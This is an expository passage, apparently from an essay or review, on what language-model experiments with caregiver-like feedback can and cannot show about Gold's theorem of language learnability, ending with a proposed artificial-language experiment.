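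### What the experiments can say about Gold's theorem

None of these experiments tests the theorem. Success on ordinary speech wouldn't contradict it, because the learner could still fail on a different text, and one model's failure wouldn't show that every learner fails.

Minimal pairs test whether a model prefers the better of two sentences, and free production tests how often its sentences are acceptable. Neither score measures identification, because a model could improve on both and still be wrong about infinitely many sentences.

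In every case, the models also received feedback only after learning most of their grammar from text. Padovani and colleagues' text-only comparison model already scored 72% on BLiMP. Mayer Martins and colleagues found that a student needed somewhere between 20 and 50 million words of text before the teacher's ratings helped it tell better stories, and Salhan and colleagues had trouble with students trained on fewer than 100 million words. As with pass-or-fail rewards, such feedback helps little until the model sometimes gets things right.

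The results for clarification requests and structural overlap do suggest that caregivers' ordinary replies contain usable information about grammar. But one child would find that information harder to extract than the reward models did. The reward models learned from many families' conversations and predict the typical reaction to an utterance, which averages out much of the noise that worried Marcus. They also score every utterance the learner produces. With 1,024 utterances in each round and up to 6,000 rounds, a model in the study by Liu and colleagues could receive about six million scores. Children have other advantages, because they see gestures and facial expressions, hear tone of voice, and can learn from the words of the reply itself.

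An experiment closer to Gold's problem would use two artificial languages, with the larger containing every sentence of the smaller and some extra ones. A model would learn from sentences that belong to both, and then receive feedback on sentences it produces. If it stopped producing the extra sentences, including types that had never received feedback, the feedback would have corrected an over-generalisation that the examples could not.
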